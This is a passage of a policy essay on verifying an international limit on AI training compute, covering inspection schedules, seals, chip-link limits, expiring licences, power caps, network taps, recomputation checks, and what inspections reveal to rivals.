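None of this needs new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips, and puts physical inspection among the few that governments could use today. Inspection takes so much labour, however, that constantly inspecting many sites is impractical.

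### How often inspectors have to come

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a site has 2,000 H100s installed and 10,000 in storage. The installed chips alone would take 146 days to reach that limit. If the run starts on them and technicians connect the stored chips within 21 days, it would reach the limit on day 42. Inspectors who come every 90 days might not find out until about seven weeks later.

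Visits every 40 days would catch the run as little as two days before it could finish, while visits every 14 days would catch the owner still filling the racks, at least 28 days before the finish. The interval between visits therefore has to be shorter than the fastest conversion, so that at least one visit falls before the new chips are in use.

An owner who knows the inspection dates can plan around them, so some visits need to come at short notice. But random timing sometimes leaves gaps long enough to miss a conversion. Inspectors who come on random days miss a 21-day conversion about one time in five if they visit once a fortnight on average, and about one time in 25 if they visit once a week on average.

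Scheduled visits cannot reliably catch a switch from inference to training, which may take only a day. An owner given 24 hours' notice might even switch back before the inspectors arrived. Monitoring has to be continuous where conversion is this fast, unless the agreement makes conversion slower.

### Watching a site between visits

Inspectors can leave numbered seals on warehouse doors, empty racks and unused network ports. Scher and Thiergart would add perimeter controls and cameras that watch the chips, measures with a precedent in nuclear agreements. A seal shows that somebody has opened a door but doesn't prevent it, so it helps only if an inspector or a camera sees the broken seal soon enough. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware for AI chips should likewise have to reveal tampering reliably rather than withstand every attack.

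A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded request and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this worldwide for under $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to the next building. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a state.

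Power and network measurements can give clues about what the chips are doing. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But if a site runs 1,000 jobs a day, only ten of them training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind, it would find nine or ten of the training jobs and raise about 50 false alarms. No one has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work. It could help inspectors decide where to look, but it couldn't prove a violation.

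Human inspectors may notice things that instruments miss. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, with the right to question employees and examine equipment. It compares hiding a training run from these inspectors to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fair for a declared site, because inspectors know where to look.

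Inspectors can also look for signs that an owner is preparing a conversion:

| Sign | What it could prepare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast switches arrive at a site that only serves customers | Joining small groups of chips into a training cluster | Replacement of old equipment |
| Workers lay liquid-cooling pipes in an air-cooled hall | Newer and denser chips | Routine modernisation |
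| The owner moves many customers to other sites | Freeing chips for training | Maintenance, or cheaper power elsewhere |
| Engineers test an inference network at full load | A long training run | A search for faults |
| Generators and contractors arrive at short notice | Rapid expansion | Unreliable grid power |

Each of these signs also occurs at sites with honest owners, so a single sign justifies asking the owner about it. Three in the same month would justify a visit.

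### Limiting the links between chips

An agreement can also make conversion slower, so that inspectors need to visit less often. The measure Scher and Thiergart develop in most detail is to leave only slow links between groups of 128 H100s. This would hinder training more than text inference, because training sends far more data between groups.

Scher and Thiergart assume that a violator would use methods developed for training across separate sites, exchanging data a hundredth as often as in ordinary training and compressing it a hundredfold. Each group would then need 13.1 megabytes per second. They set the limit at 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) per second, which is enough for the 85 kilobytes per second that text inference needs but only about a hundredth of what even this kind of training would need.

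A violator could instead put different layers of the model in different groups, which would exchange intermediate results. Scher and Thiergart calculate that this arrangement could process about 1,250 tokens per second under the limit, even with hundredfold compression. Meta processed about 2.6 million per second when it trained Llama 3.1.

The limit would also hinder legitimate work. Loading Llama 3.1 into a group at 125 kilobytes per second would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would open a faster link occasionally, for instance every 48 hours. The faster link would be of little use for ordinary training. At 6.2 seconds a step, 48 hours is about 28,000 steps, and in the tests described earlier a small model was already much worse when the groups exchanged data only every 1,000 steps. Customers who generate images or video might need more capacity than the limit allows, and would then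 have to use sites under closer supervision.

Reinforcement learning is the most serious difficulty. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that the inference it relies on could continue under the limit while a smaller set of chips elsewhere updated the model. The post also identifies an obstacle to this, since the inference chips need frequent new copies of the model. At 1 megabit per second, a copy of a model the size of INTELLECT-2 would take about six days to arrive. The limit would therefore slow reinforcement learning too, by an amount that depends on how often the faster link opens and how old a copy the training can tolerate.

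Scher and Thiergart think the limit could be ready in less than two years, and they present their numbers as an illustration, not a final proposal. Ansari calls limits built into the chips speculative but expects limits on equipment outside the chips to need only ordinary engineering. The two assessments are compatible because Scher and Thiergart's version relies on outside equipment.

How long it takes to undo the limit depends on how engineers impose it. They could reverse a switch setting within minutes. If they instead removed the fast switches and cables, the owner would need about six weeks to rewire the site with spare switches, or five months if it had to order the switches first, by the central estimates given earlier. The spare switches should therefore be kept under seal as well.

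### Changing the chips

Chips that could run models but not train them would make conversion slower still, because the owner would have to replace them. Such chips still need development, and their owners couldn't use them for training research and would probably resell them for less. The chips would also block the first long training run more reliably than they would block later reinforcement learning.

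An expiring licence works on any kind of chip. A regulator sends each chip a signed code that permits a certain period or amount of work, and the chip slows down if no new code arrives. In one design Ansari describes, the chip falls to 1% of its normal speed. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would then take eight years instead of 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

Until the licence runs out, though, the owner can do anything with the chips. A 90-day licence would leave ample time for that run. A 14-day licence would permit about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips, which is below the limit, but ten times as much on 100,000 chips. Licensing a number of operations for the whole site is therefore safer than licensing a number of days.

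Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by licence. Making such a system secure against a state that can study the chip in a laboratory is much harder. One design spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, each of which needs a valid code. According to Ansari, 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. But the locks have to be built in during manufacture. Ansari cites an estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years before enough chips in use had them.

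The political drawbacks may be greater than the technical ones. Whoever issues the licences could switch off the chips that another country's hospitals and banks rely on, along with those used for its training runs. Some proposals would therefore require several governments to agree before a chip stops working. An agreement would also have to say what happens when they disagree. If the licences then lapse, one government can shut down the others' chips, and if they renew automatically, one government can protect a violator.

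Existing AI chips could get a separate *secure processor*, housed with the chip in an enclosure that detects tampering. Researchers call this design FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The processor could count operations, record what is in the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. If someone opened the enclosure, the system could destroy the AI chip.

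Scher and Thiergart estimate that a simple version, which only confirms the chip's location, would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. More ambitious versions would take longer. Someone has to handle every chip, so the method works only on chips that governments have already found. It could also slow the chips down, because all their data would pass through the secure processor. Ansari found no published measurement of the slowdown.

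### Changing the site

Capping a site's power feed requires only standard electrical equipment. The hypothetical site has 150 MW connected but uses 17 MW. If the utility replaced the site's transformers with smaller ones that supply 20 MW, the site could run about 11,500 H100s. For the owner with 90,000 stored chips, the breakout time for 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from 93 days to about 258. The 50 MW limit in the earlier calculation added only 20 days, so a cap lengthens breakout time most when it is close to what the site already uses.

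A new large transformer takes years to arrive, but an owner could bring in fuel cells within three or four months, and a government could requisition mobile generators sooner. Inspectors would have a good chance of seeing the fuel cells or generators outside the building. The cap places no burden on an honest owner today, but it prevents the owner from expanding quickly when new customers arrive.

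Parts can also be stored under seal somewhere else, as Iran's surplus centrifuges were at Natanz. This mainly provides warning rather than delay, since trucks could bring the parts back within days of someone breaking the seal. Switches are better to store than chips because they cost less to leave idle and the site can't expand its training cluster much without them. The owner would need some access to the stored parts for repairs, with an inspector recording each part that leaves.

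Governments could go further and gather the chips into a few monitored sites. Scher and Thiergart note that companies could still own their chips and customers could still use them remotely. Plan A takes this approach with its licensed data centres. Monitoring fewer sites would take fewer inspectors, and chips found anywhere else would be suspect. Building enough halls could take two years or more, and some companies would lose the advantage of being close to their customers.

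Gathering chips in one place makes a breakout faster if the host government expels the inspectors. If 120,000 H100s were split evenly among twelve separate sites, each site would need 292 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The same chips in one hall with fast links would need 24 days. Governments that gather chips therefore have good reason to limit the links between the chips too.

The times in the last column below are judgements, drawn from the upgrade times in earlier sections:

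| Measure | Readiness | Cost to legitimate users | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between groups of 128 chips | Under two years | Slow loading of models, trouble with images and video | 6 weeks with spare switches, 5 months without |
| Inference-only chips | Still to develop | No training or research on the same chips | 5 months or more, to replace them |
| Expiring licences | Years, for a version that could resist a state | Loss of service if a renewal fails | Unknown |
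| Secure processors on existing chips | 2–3 years for the simplest version | Possible loss of speed | 5 months or more if tampering destroys the chip |
| Capped power feed | Ready | No quick growth | 3–4 months with fuel cells, over 2 years with a new transformer |
| Parts under seal elsewhere | Ready | Slower repairs | Days |
| Few monitored sites | Ready once the halls exist | Moving costs, less choice of location | Weeks to move chips out, but perhaps a day to start training in place |

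### Why proposals combine measures

A determined state could probably defeat any one of these measures, given enough time and money. Baker and colleagues therefore describe six layers of verification, each of which could reveal a violation on its own: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things such as power use, protection and rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

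If three independent checks each catch a violation 70% of the time, all three miss it less than 3% of the time. Real checks are not fully independent. For example, one corrupt technician might be able to falsify the readings from both the network tap and the power sensor, so it helps if different people or countries run the checks.

Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start almost immediately, but nobody can say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In a state that punishes whole families for disloyalty, a lack of whistleblowers would be weak evidence of compliance.

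Delays don't add up as reliably as checks do, because an owner can undo several measures at once, for example by rewiring a site while waiting for fuel cells. A second measure lengthens the conversion only if it takes longer to undo than the first, or if the owner can't start undoing it until the first has been undone. A measure that adds no delay can still help by giving inspectors another sign of conversion to notice.

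### Checking what the chips are running

Slower conversion leaves more time to respond, but inspectors may also want direct evidence of what the chips are doing. Several designs from 2026 are meant to provide it without revealing the owner's models or data to a rival. They begin with a *network tap*, a device that copies the data passing along a cable.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes a *hash*, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspectors get only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors can pick some hashes and require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the work was permitted. If the owner submits different data, its hash won't match.

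Matching data shows what went into a chip and what came out, but the chip could also be doing hidden work in between. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* addresses this by having a trusted computer repeat a randomly chosen piece of work. If the permitted model, given the recorded input, predicts the recorded output almost perfectly, the output can carry almost no information from secret work.

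By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a group of 128 H100s writes about 8,000 tokens per second. If the repeated computation left one bit of uncertainty per token, up to 1 kilobyte of unexplained data could leave the group each second. At that rate, sending one full set of changes to Llama 3.1 would take 94 days, even with the changes compressed a hundredfold. The method would therefore stop a group from taking part in most joint training runs, but it might not stop someone from smuggling out a short message.

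Random checks favour the inspectors, because a violator has to pass every one. If inspectors test one output in a thousand and a violation requires 10,000 false outputs, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 22,000. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites criticism, relies on this advantage. It aims for a system that owners could fit to existing data centres within months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware and ideally less than 1%. The system wouldn't rely on seals or secret keys alone.

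Critics of the draft have focused on false alarms. A mismatch may come from cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software. If inspectors ran 5 million checks a day and one in a million failed for an innocent reason, they would have five false alarms to explain every day. They might dismiss a real violation as another false alarm, particularly after months in which every alarm had been harmless. The draft proposes measuring the usual causes of error in advance and agreeing on a procedure for determining whether the cause was malfunction or malice, but nobody has yet written that procedure.

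Checking a computation by repeating it also requires that it give the same answer both times. The draft reports that inference jobs did so in tests, even on different machines. One critic accepted this for inference but expected that making every training job repeatable would slow most real work considerably. A first system would therefore probably cover only inference, which would still be useful because chips that are verifiably busy with inference can't be training.

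The equipment is less advanced than the theory. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved engineering questions, such as whether a signal is still strong enough after a tap has split the light in a fibre, and whether factories could make enough taps that can handle the traffic inside a cluster. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a 2026 progress report by Amodo, an engineering firm. Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms, but it graded the security of the computers that repeat the work, the means of proving that taps are properly installed, and physical audits as "not on track". Attempts to defeat the repeated computations had not begun. Lucid Computing is a vendor in this field, so it has some interest in stressing how much remains to be done.

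Astral Codex Ten says that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. That is plausible for a trial at cooperative sites but looks optimistic for a system that two rival states would trust, since IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on technical verification, even by a generous measure. Interest in the field is wider, however. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get reliable evidence about AI systems.

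The cost of hardware also limits testing. IFP estimates that a modern rack-scale system costs over $3 million and a good test cluster costs tens of millions. It proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams that cheat. A pilot data centre with all the tools installed would follow. Until trials like these take place, claims about how well the tools resist cheating will remain mostly untested.

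*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* leaves undeclared chips out of its scope, so even if the system worked perfectly, governments would still have to search for hidden sites by other means. IFP expects that governments wanting an agreement today would have to accept large-scale inspections or switch data centres off.

### What inspections give away

The inspections that best measure latent capability also reveal the most about a site and its owner. A rival could learn from a count of installed chips how much computing power the site has now. An inventory of spare capacity also includes the owner's orders, contracts and building plans, from which a competitor could work out when the owner expects to launch its next model. A hostile government could also learn from the inventory that, for example, the site needs five months to expand because it lacks switches, and would then know to block exports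 of switches.

The August 2026 article in War on the Rocks presents this problem as central to AI verification. Its example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare and monitor large training runs. Records of chip use that confirm compliance could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

The article argues that better technology can increase the risk of shared records revealing sensitive information. The same AI system that finds a prohibited run in a set of records can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Records that look harmless today may reveal more when a rival examines them with better software in five years. If governments respond by sharing less, there is more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more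 intrusive checks.

One reply is to change who sees the information. In the article's example, the two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would receive narrowly defined records and ask for access to a site only when the evidence pointed to a violation. Neither government would hold the other's raw data, though each would have to trust the secretariat's staff not to pass it on.

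Inspectors could also measure less. A War on the Rocks article uses *filterability* to describe a system that separates the answer about compliance from all other information and lets the inspected side check what inspectors have collected and kept. For spare capacity, the secretariat might report only whether a site could exceed the threshold within 180 days, without giving the number of chips or the part that limits them. A rival would still learn something from a change in the answer, but far less than from the full inventory. According to the article, nobody knows whether this kind of filtering would hold up against a state.

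The designs for repeating computations offer three ways to keep the data private. The owner can rerun the computations inside an enclosure that the inspectors control, the inspectors can rerun them inside one that the owner controls, or the owner can supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs still take far too much computation for large training runs, according to research that Ansari cites. IFP describes another option, an AI inspector that reads the confidential records, reports only whether the owner has broken the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

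Wiping a machine so that both sides can be sure the data is gone is difficult. In an early test by Amodo, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping the storage drives outside the rack might cut the time to under an hour.

Engineers can reduce how much an inspection reveals, but governments still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgements, since instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed on-site inspectors. Negotiators on AI could end up with a similar bargain that limits the chips already installed but leaves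 out spare capacity because neither side will let the other examine it.
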